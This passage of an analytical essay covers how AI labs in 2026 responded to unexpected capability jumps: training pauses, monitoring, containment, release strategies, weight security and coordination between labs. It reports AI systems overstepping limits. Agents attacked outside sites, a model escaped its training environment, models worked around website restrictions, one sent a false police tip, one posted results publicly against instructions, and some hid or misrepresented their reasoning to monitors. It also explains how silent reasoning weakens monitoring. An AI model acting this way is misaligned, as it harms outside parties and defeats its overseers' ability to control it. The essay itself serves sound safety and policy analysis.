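On August 7, OpenAI warned that Astra might have critical hacking ability, which is the closest public case to an unexpected capability jump. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's own tests prompted the warning before the model had done anything wrong.

OpenAI acted before it was certain. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, expanded its testing and voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. It also began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that much of the paused work was still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue.

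The delay was short. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) called Astra "just-released" on September 4, four weeks after the warning. Marcus complained that Astra made one of the few available safety tools, monitoring a model's written reasoning, less useful. Astra could apparently solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called a massive jump. A monitor will miss more if a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

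OpenAI's newer monitors also inspect a model's internal activity and its actions, so they can still catch some of what a silent model does. But OpenAI's safety framework tracks three areas, and none of them covers silent reasoning. The company's policy made it slow down over Astra's hacking but did not require any delay over silent reasoning, which could weaken its monitoring. A real jump in capability could easily include an improvement like this that nobody had written a threshold for.

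It's hard to say what the four weeks cost OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was so popular. OpenAI was short of chips to run the model, so it probably could not have served everyone who wanted Astra in August either.

### Pauses in training

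OpenAI also said in its August 18 announcement that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones.

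OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A lab that used 50,000 chips to run its newest models would need about 10,000 more to monitor them, and those chips could not do research or serve customers. This may eventually set a lab back more than the two-week halt, because it continues for as long as the lab keeps monitoring.

Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own about two weeks later. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model assumed it was in a simulation, and continued to do so after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.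 Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security since April.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. This time a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

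Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the response had not improved as much. Under the procedure it announced in August, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. They missed that deadline by about two hours. The shutdown was presumably hard to test realistically without interrupting expensive training, but a lab with a much stronger model would depend on it.

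OpenAI's two pauses were separate events, though some news reports mentioned them close together. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to one stage of training for certain models. The September pause was broader and covered training, tests and any use of the most capable models with tools. It is easy to misread because OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing other incidents on government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts it as the company's second pause in three months.

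OpenAI set no end date for its September pause. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It also decided to start a new training run rather than continue training the model that had escaped, which meant giving up some of the work it had already paid for. On November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported, but they named no outside body to verify it. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

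Former insiders welcomed the pauses with reservations. Helen Toner, who voted as a director to dismiss Altman in 2023, thought the August pause could guide future cases. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that labs should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set the length of a delay in advance. Adler wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The September condition for resuming is closer to Toner's idea than the two weeks set in August, but only OpenAI could judge whether it had met the condition.

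### Incidents that came out late

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after learning that it was responsible. Other incidents took much longer to become public. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of the company's agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters wrote about it, and that unnamed employees had known for weeks. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, but the authorities learned of it only in September.

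The two kinds of delay need different remedies. A duty to report could have helped with the wiki, because at least some staff knew and the company kept quiet. But such a duty has no effect until somebody notices the problem, which Anthropic had trouble doing.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

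In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic was slow to notice what Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing, even though it was a small model the company had released in 2025 and not an unexpectedly strong system. It would be risky to assume that a lab would quickly notice what a much more capable model was doing, especially if that model were trying to hide it. Cutting off a model's internet access during tests helps, but it also makes the tests less realistic.

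Outside testers have little time to catch what a lab misses. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get as little as five days.

### What Anthropic's November delays buy

In his essay of November 30, Amodei announced several delays. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one model and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would apply a 14-day waiting period to each new model that "advances the frontier".

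Lotz reported that Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had led to the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei considered a six-week delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with could check whether the delay was real, if they can see how the company uses its chips and are free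 to report what they find.

Even a real delay can have a small effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would postpone later milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Effect on full automation of AI research | Effect on AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
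|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI accelerates | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, only 5–7% of its length. The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its research during the delay. Its staff can still run smaller experiments, improve other models and find better training methods, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks the model understates the effect a little.

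A waiting period has a larger effect than postponing a single training run because it repeatedly slows the feedback from one model to the next. Suppose a new model would double the speed of a lab's research. If the lab has to wait 14 days before using the model, it does 14 days' worth of research in that time instead of 28. The same delay recurs with the next model, and each later model also arrives later than it otherwise would have.

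These estimates depend on generous assumptions. For the longer waiting period, the rule is assumed to start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic could end it at any time. A lab might avoid much of the effect by using many slightly improved models, none of which counted as an advance. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from wide ranges of possible results.

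If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer from its first day, even if the delay barely postpones powerful AI. Amodei wrote in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because developers had no good use for the extra time. Models were too weak then to show how a dangerous one might behave, but researchers can now study deception and cheating directly.

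The waiting period is the most useful of these measures for an unexpected jump. Once staff recognised that the new model was better than the last one, it would stay out of capabilities research for two weeks, even if they had not proved that it was dangerous or worked out exactly how strong it was. However, the experiment does not restrict other internal uses, and two weeks may be too short to understand a model that is a year ahead of schedule.

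### Findings that a lab has to contain

In late 2026, AI systems began to make discoveries about cryptography that were risky to publish. The cryptography that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates relies on mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in a reasonable time. A model that finds a faster way to solve one of these problems can endanger systems it has never accessed.

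In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption within weeks. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack did not break the main American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep switching to the new methods.

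Another set of findings concerned weaknesses in cryptography that people use now. OpenAI and Anthropic reported these to the US government without publishing them. The Record reported in December that American officials then urged a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

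The two labs replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The labs noticed the problem themselves, limited who could see it and told the government, which is much of what critics had wanted after the summer's incidents. But a discovery is harder to contain than a model, because encrypting the weights doesn't protect a method that several people have already read, and a rival with a similar model may find the same method independently. In December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs.

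The government's role in the episode was also limited. The agency reportedly asked for a pause, and the companies responded with measures they chose themselves. Officials relied on the labs to tell them the weaknesses existed, much as RAND's players had expected to rely on private companies for technical help.

### How far these cases are from a full jump

| Case | What was unexpected | Who noticed first | What the lab restricted | Main known cost |
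|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Convincing text | OpenAI's researchers | The larger versions, for up to nine months | Accusations of hype |
| Mythos Preview | Skill at finding security flaws | Anthropic's staff | General sale, for about two months | Lost sales and free use |
| Hugging Face | Cooperation between agents, and attacks on outsiders | One OpenAI team saw early signs, and Hugging Face caught the attack | The prototype, then some tests and training | Slower research and more monitoring |
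| Astra | Possibly critical hacking ability | OpenAI's staff, in tests | Insecure internal work, and release for about four weeks | Delayed research and sales |
| September escape | A model outside its training environment | An automatic monitor | Training, tests and tool use for the strongest models | An abandoned training run |
| False police tip | Action on a real website | Not disclosed | Live internet access in tests | Less realistic tests |
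| Cryptography | Weaknesses in systems now in use | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to the findings | Tighter limits on research |

None of these labs had to abandon all its plans at once. Mythos Preview and Astra were alarming mainly for their hacking ability, which both companies already tested for. OpenAI had defined a critical level of that ability years before Astra came near it. After an unexpected jump in general capability, a model might far exceed expectations in AI research, hacking and biology at the same time, and staff would have to decide which problem to deal with first.

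The summer pauses are also weak evidence of what a lab would do alone. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within weeks of each other, after similar incidents and under heavy public pressure, so neither gave its closest rival much of an advantage, and both pauses were short and partial. The longest restriction in the table, nine months for GPT-2, applied to a model that earned its developer nothing, and no lab has yet held back its most valuable model for that long.

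Investigators could also reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents left thousands of readable messages and wrote out much of their reasoning. A much more capable model might leave less evidence, because it was hiding its actions or no longer needed to write out its reasoning. Astra's silent reasoning suggests that this could happen well before any model is superintelligent.

These are only the cases that labs chose to publish or journalists uncovered. The German wiki incident stayed secret for weeks even though the agents had acted on a public website. Outsiders would have much less to find if a lab trained an unexpectedly strong model and kept it on its own computers.

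## Whether to keep the system inside the lab or release it

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest models. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. The sources said that the strongest unreleased models were hard, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors.

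Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted to stop training. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company is also responsible for how it trains models and uses them internally. Neither company described a finding that would make it withhold a model permanently.

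Amodei still considers a halt to training new models infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Lifland instead wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations with China failed.

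In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. After an unexpected jump in capability, the documents written for the expected model would no longer apply, so the lab would have to stop training and write new ones. But these are early guidelines, and OpenAI admits that documentation as rigorous as the aviation industry's is still an aspiration.

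### The case for keeping it inside

Releasing the system gives many more people the chance to misuse it. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to cause mass harm. A product with 100 million customers would then reach about 100 of them, while a lab with 2,000 employees would probably have none. Filters help, but a determined person can keep trying. If a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The lab can lower that chance by closing accounts after a few blocked requests.

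However, employees often use models that have fewer safeguards. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from July 2026, predicts that internal models will lack many of the refusals that labs build into public ones. So although keeping the model inside the lab greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse it, a malicious employee, or a spy with an employee's password, could do more damage than a customer could.

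Once a lab releases a model's weights for download, it can't recall them. Anyone with a copy can run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the lab can't monitor those copies. Soon after an unexpected jump in capability, staff would be making this permanent decision without yet knowing the limits of the model's abilities. This is close to a decisive argument against publishing the weights at that stage. It is a much weaker argument against selling access to a model that runs on the lab's own computers, since the lab can switch that service off. But switching it off wouldn't erase what customers had learned from the model, and rivals may already have trained their own models on its answers.

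Holding the model back also allows time for testing. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its safety standards. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes two researchers on OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of a new model in September. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt too, but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

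The usual argument for release is that real use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI drew this conclusion from its long-running model, but it found the failures during limited, monitored use by its own staff. Its experience supports small trials and gives little reason to release a poorly understood model to the public.

Delay also costs money. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that a frontier model earns good margins only until competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens the time it has to earn them. Ball adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. A large jump in capability should give the lab longer before competitors catch up, which would make a few weeks' delay easier to bear, but a permanent ban on releases would be much harder to afford. *Model access for third-parties* puts the chance that the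 Mythos generation is the last one sold to nearly anyone at only about 10%.

### Harm from internal use

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that developing and testing models internally gets riskier as the models become more capable. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, which a ban on public releases would not have prevented.

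Keeping a model inside the lab could also speed up recursive self-improvement. If the lab doesn't sell access, it can use the chips that would have served customers for research. A lab that withholds a model for safety therefore needs to limit internal use too, or it may build the next model sooner.

Outsiders would fall further behind in the meantime. *Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and uses the AI Futures Project's forecasts to estimate what such a lag would mean. The figures show how many times faster AI would make software research:

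| Date in the forecast | With the best internal model | With access three months late | With access six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

A three-month lag would make insiders about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028 and about 20 times as fast by May 2029. These numbers assume a very steep acceleration, and according to the essay they probably overstate the gap because outside groups would work on tasks where AI helps less. Still, a lag that does outside safety researchers little harm today could later leave them unable to keep up with what the lab is doing.

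A lab can also give such researchers access without a general release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine models and safeguards in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The pilot has rules for settling disputes and publishing findings. This partly answers the complaint that nobody outside can check the lab, though four organisations are still very few. Public access also has limits. In replies to *Model access for third-parties*, several safety researchers said that the safeguards on Anthropic's public Fable model blocked some of their legitimate work.

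### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, argues in detail against keeping such a system secret. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the company that builds it to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. He thinks its leaders would fear that disclosure would cause a public backlash, make rivals race harder or get them shut down.

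Events in 2026 fit this prediction only in part. Anthropic publicised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude, so labs don't hide everything their internal models can do. But a famous proof is good publicity, and a lab might be much less eager to announce that its model could replace its own researchers.

Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to check whether the AI was aligned, meaning it pursued the aims its developers intended. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of the checkers' warnings to take seriously. He expects a company to tell the president because a whistleblower could otherwise alarm the White House into shutting down the project. A president who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

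Kokotajlo compares an AGI project to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and concluded that the test was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside the AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

A small team can often find and fix an ordinary fault. The dangerous faults are those that lead the system to stop people from noticing or fixing them, and once the system is more capable than its overseers, one of these could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for such faults. The search would probably improve by less than that, since a model that can fool fifty experts may also fool 5,000 who use the same methods. But a larger group would also try different methods, and one of those might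 work.

Secrecy would be dangerous even if the AI were aligned, because the people controlling it could use it to take over the government. They might start with a less ambitious goal. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear they will be tried for earlier reckless decisions if they give up power, so they ask their AIs how to avoid a trial.

One reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that telling the government would only move this power from the company to the president, and that no procedure exists for humanity as a whole to decide what a superintelligence should value. That is a good objection to openness as a complete solution. But people can't resist a takeover they don't know about, so openness could still help even without such a procedure.

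Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify a race that the least careful developer would win. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knows, just as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

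Another reader doubted that this applies to American companies, which probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If a lab published its system's scores, competitors could learn which research direction works and raise money more easily. If it gave outsiders access, competitors could train their own models on the system's answers. Others replied that people in the industry, and their investors, mostly know what is happening anyway. Openness may also slow investment if companies can't keep their discoveries to themselves. Nobody in the exchange had a good estimate of how large either effect would be.

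Kokotajlo proposes a middle course between full secrecy and releasing weights for download. Companies would publish their internal models' best scores once those models reached an agreed level, and would publish their safety arguments for comment. Employees could criticise those arguments publicly without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model a company still used internally.

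The reader who had worried about rivals also asked about misuse, but accepted that a lab could monitor use well if it limited how much each researcher used the system. People could audit perhaps 0.1% of the transcripts with help from AI. If 10,000 researchers held 1,000 conversations each, that sample would be 10,000 transcripts, which a modest team could read. A lab would still be unwise to admit 10,000 people on the first day after a jump, when nobody knew what to look for. It could start with fifty and add more as its monitoring improved. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in the argument, and even less confident in his specific proposals.

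### Gradual release after a sudden jump

OpenAI argues that releasing models gradually makes them safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, the company writes that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, a developer learns how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

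The argument is reasonable when each model is slightly better than the last, but an unexpected jump is a discontinuity, at least for the lab that has one. OpenAI writes that in a discontinuous world, a developer should treat its systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants, and that it did this when it initially withheld GPT-2. By that reasoning, a lab that has just had a jump should be reluctant to release the model.

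Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history "in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each step, so the release was an early example of the policy that OpenAI now contrasts with it. He has a good case, since OpenAI did release the model in four sizes over nine months.

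A lab could also release weaker versions of the system first, using copies saved earlier in training or smaller models trained to imitate the strong one. If the new model were a year ahead of schedule, the lab could release a version three months ahead of schedule, watch what happened, and release a stronger one later. People would get practice with each level of ability before the next arrived. This works only while no rival releases something stronger. Each weaker version also needs its own tests, since it may share the full model's faults. Releasing in stages doesn't protect the public from the full model's use inside the lab.

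### Whether containment would last

Even a lab that never releases the model may not stay the only one with such a system. A thief could copy the weights, employees could take the methods elsewhere, or a rival could make the same discovery. The model could also act outside the limits set for it.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes five levels of security for model weights. Each level should usually stop attackers with certain resources:

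| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
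| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach security level 5. Google DeepMind's 2026 standard, which covers threats from insiders and well-resourced criminals, is roughly level 3.

An unexpected jump in capability can make a lab's existing security inadequate. Suppose the lab expected a model that ten-person gangs would try to steal, and protected it at security level 3. If the model is valuable enough for a foreign government to make stealing it a top priority, the lab needs level 5, which it can't build in a few weeks.

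The lab can slow down a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the system that stores the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. If the lab limited the rate to a megabyte per second, copying would take more than 11 days, and the security team would have a much better chance of noticing. The lab would also have to stop people from carrying out physical drives.

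Such limits don't protect methods, which staff can carry in their heads and which can spread quickly. In an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on its internal Slack, but the model also followed a public competition's instructions and posted the result there. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but several competitors had already seen it, and its method was credited in a series of later records, which fell from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of those records came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

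The improvement was small and the competition was public, so no harm followed. But if the idea had caused a capability jump, deleting the post would not have contained it.

Lotz reported that the leading American labs are close in capability, so rivals may not need a leak to catch up. A rival that is three months behind could build a similar model in about that time if the leader's progress had been ordinary. After a jump worth a year of progress, the same rival might need fifteen months at its old rate, or just a few weeks if it was already trying the same idea. The leading lab can't tell which. Lifland thinks a slowdown of years is necessary, and he doubts that even the American lead over China is anywhere near that long. Keeping the system inside one lab can therefore give it time for a particular job, such as fixing software or improving monitoring, but probably not enough to solve alignment.

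The model's own actions are the hardest of these routes to forecast. OpenAI's long-running model spent about an hour looking for a way around its sandbox before it posted its result, while earlier models had given up. OpenAI has since strengthened its controls. According to EconoTimes's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company trains models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It also tests the barriers by having teams of its models try to break out.

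OpenAI doesn't claim that these barriers are unbreakable. After an unexpected jump in capability, the models that tested the barriers would also be weaker than the one behind them, so a single copy of the new model might get through a barrier that had stopped a hundred copies of the old one. The lab would have good reason to keep the new model away from tools and networks until it had added protections that don't depend on the old tests.

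### Five labs and one mistake

If several labs have a similar model, the least cautious of them can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose release would do serious harm, and each of five labs has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases its model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The problem gets worse as more labs catch up. In this example, the risk is 10% with one lab and 19% with two. The time just after a jump is the safest in this respect, because only one lab has to get the decision right.

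Real labs' mistakes are correlated, because the labs hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same tests. A flaw in one test could mislead them all. If all five labs always made the same judgement, the chance of any release would be only 10%, but if a release happened, all five would release at once. The true figure is probably between 10% and 41%.

One lab's mistake can also change other labs' decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Such a policy could turn one mistake into several, though it doesn't make the first release more likely. The policy makes some sense when a second release would add no harm, but a second release can still make things worse if it brings new users or weaker safeguards.

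The labs could lower the risk by deciding together. If five labs each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a model safe, and released it only after a majority judged it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.9%. Shared blind spots would make the real improvement smaller. If a sixth lab ignored the vote and had its own 10% chance of error, the overall chance of a wrong release would rise to about 11%. Siddiqui reported in September 2026 that, at a staff meeting, Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rivals, but that agreement might be difficult to reach.

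Excessive caution is less of a problem for the public than excessive confidence. The public misses out on a safe and useful model only if every lab that has one wrongly withholds it. If five labs decide independently and each has a 10% chance of making that mistake, all five would make it about once in 100,000 cases. But a lab that is far ahead could keep the benefits from everyone for as long as its lead lasts.

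Governments can also overrule a lab's choice. Evans (2026) wrote in July that the United States had lifted its export controls on Anthropic's latest models, after a process with no clear rules, while OpenAI's newest model was still under some kind of restriction. Even if a lab plans a staged release, officials may decide which customers get the model first.

### Between secrecy and general release

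A lab could release the model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or sell the model's results without letting customers use the model itself. It could share the model with government evaluators, or announce what the model can do without giving anyone access. It could also stop using the model and store the weights offline, or delete them. Mills reports that some people favour selling results. Companies would keep frontier models internal, and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

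The best choice depends on what has jumped:

| Course | Jump in hacking | Jump in AI research | General jump with signs of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Good, if defenders get access first | Poor, because it spreads the speed-up | Poor, because wider use adds risk |
| Selling results only | Good for finding flaws in customers' own software | Good for science, risky for training methods | Suitable only for results that others can check |
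| Government evaluators | Useful, but agencies may want the model for attacks | Very useful, because outsiders might notice nothing | Very useful, if they work inside the lab |
| Announcing the ability only | Helps defenders prepare, but also alerts attackers | Makes oversight possible, but spurs rivals | Warns labs that use similar methods |
| Shelving | Leaves flaws for a rival to find | Stops the model from building its successors | Good while staff investigate |
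| Deleting | Wastes a tool for defence | Does little if staff can repeat the run | A last resort against theft |

In the hacking case, the lab's lead is useful only if defenders can use the time to fix flaws. Suppose the model finds 2,000 serious flaws and software maintainers can fix 500 a month, so fixing them all would take four months. If a rival were three months behind, about 500 flaws would still be open when it caught up, compared with all 2,000 if the lab had shelved the model. The lab could choose which flaws to report first and use the model to write fixes.

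The lab could do much of this without giving customers access, by running the model on a customer's software and sending back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Each list would be dangerous until the customer had finished the repairs, so the lab would have to protect the lists almost as carefully as the model. General access might come later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that Astra had reached the company's critical level for hacking, and OpenAI released the model within days with stronger safeguards. It made that decision after weeks of extra testing, and its staff already knew what kind of danger to look for.

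If the jump is in the system's ability to do AI research, the main danger comes from the lab's own use, and wider access would help rivals speed up too. The lab would have to restrict its own use, for example with a waiting period. It could still sell the model's work in medicine or mathematics, but selling a better method for training AI would spread the jump to whoever bought it.

Announcing the ability would matter most if the lab kept the system internal, because customers and officials might otherwise see no sign of it. The lab could publish the model's score and the limits it had set on internal use while keeping the method secret. Rivals would still learn that a large gain was possible, which might be the most valuable hint they could get. If the lab considered that too dangerous, it could first tell a government evaluator and a few outside experts, and fix a date for telling the public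 so that the secret didn't become permanent by default.

If the jump in capability is general and the model shows signs of misalignment, the lab can't rely on the model's work. Software it writes could contain a deliberate flaw, and a business plan could serve the model's own aims. A formal mathematical proof is safer because a simple program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Few results that customers would pay for are this easy to check. A staged release would also be a mistake, even with good filters against misuse, because those filters detect customers with bad intentions, while the danger in this case comes from the model itself.

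The natural first step is to shelve the system. Staff could encrypt the weights, store them offline and divide the key among five people so that using it required any three of them. If only two of the five worked for the company, its managers could not restart the model on their own. Outside evaluators and a few researchers could still study the model inside the lab, in short sessions and without giving it tools.

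Deleting the weights would rule out their theft or escape. But it would also destroy the best evidence of what had gone wrong, and staff who still had the code and data could train a similar model in a few months. The lab would therefore also have to decide what to do about the training method, which several employees may be able to write down from memory.
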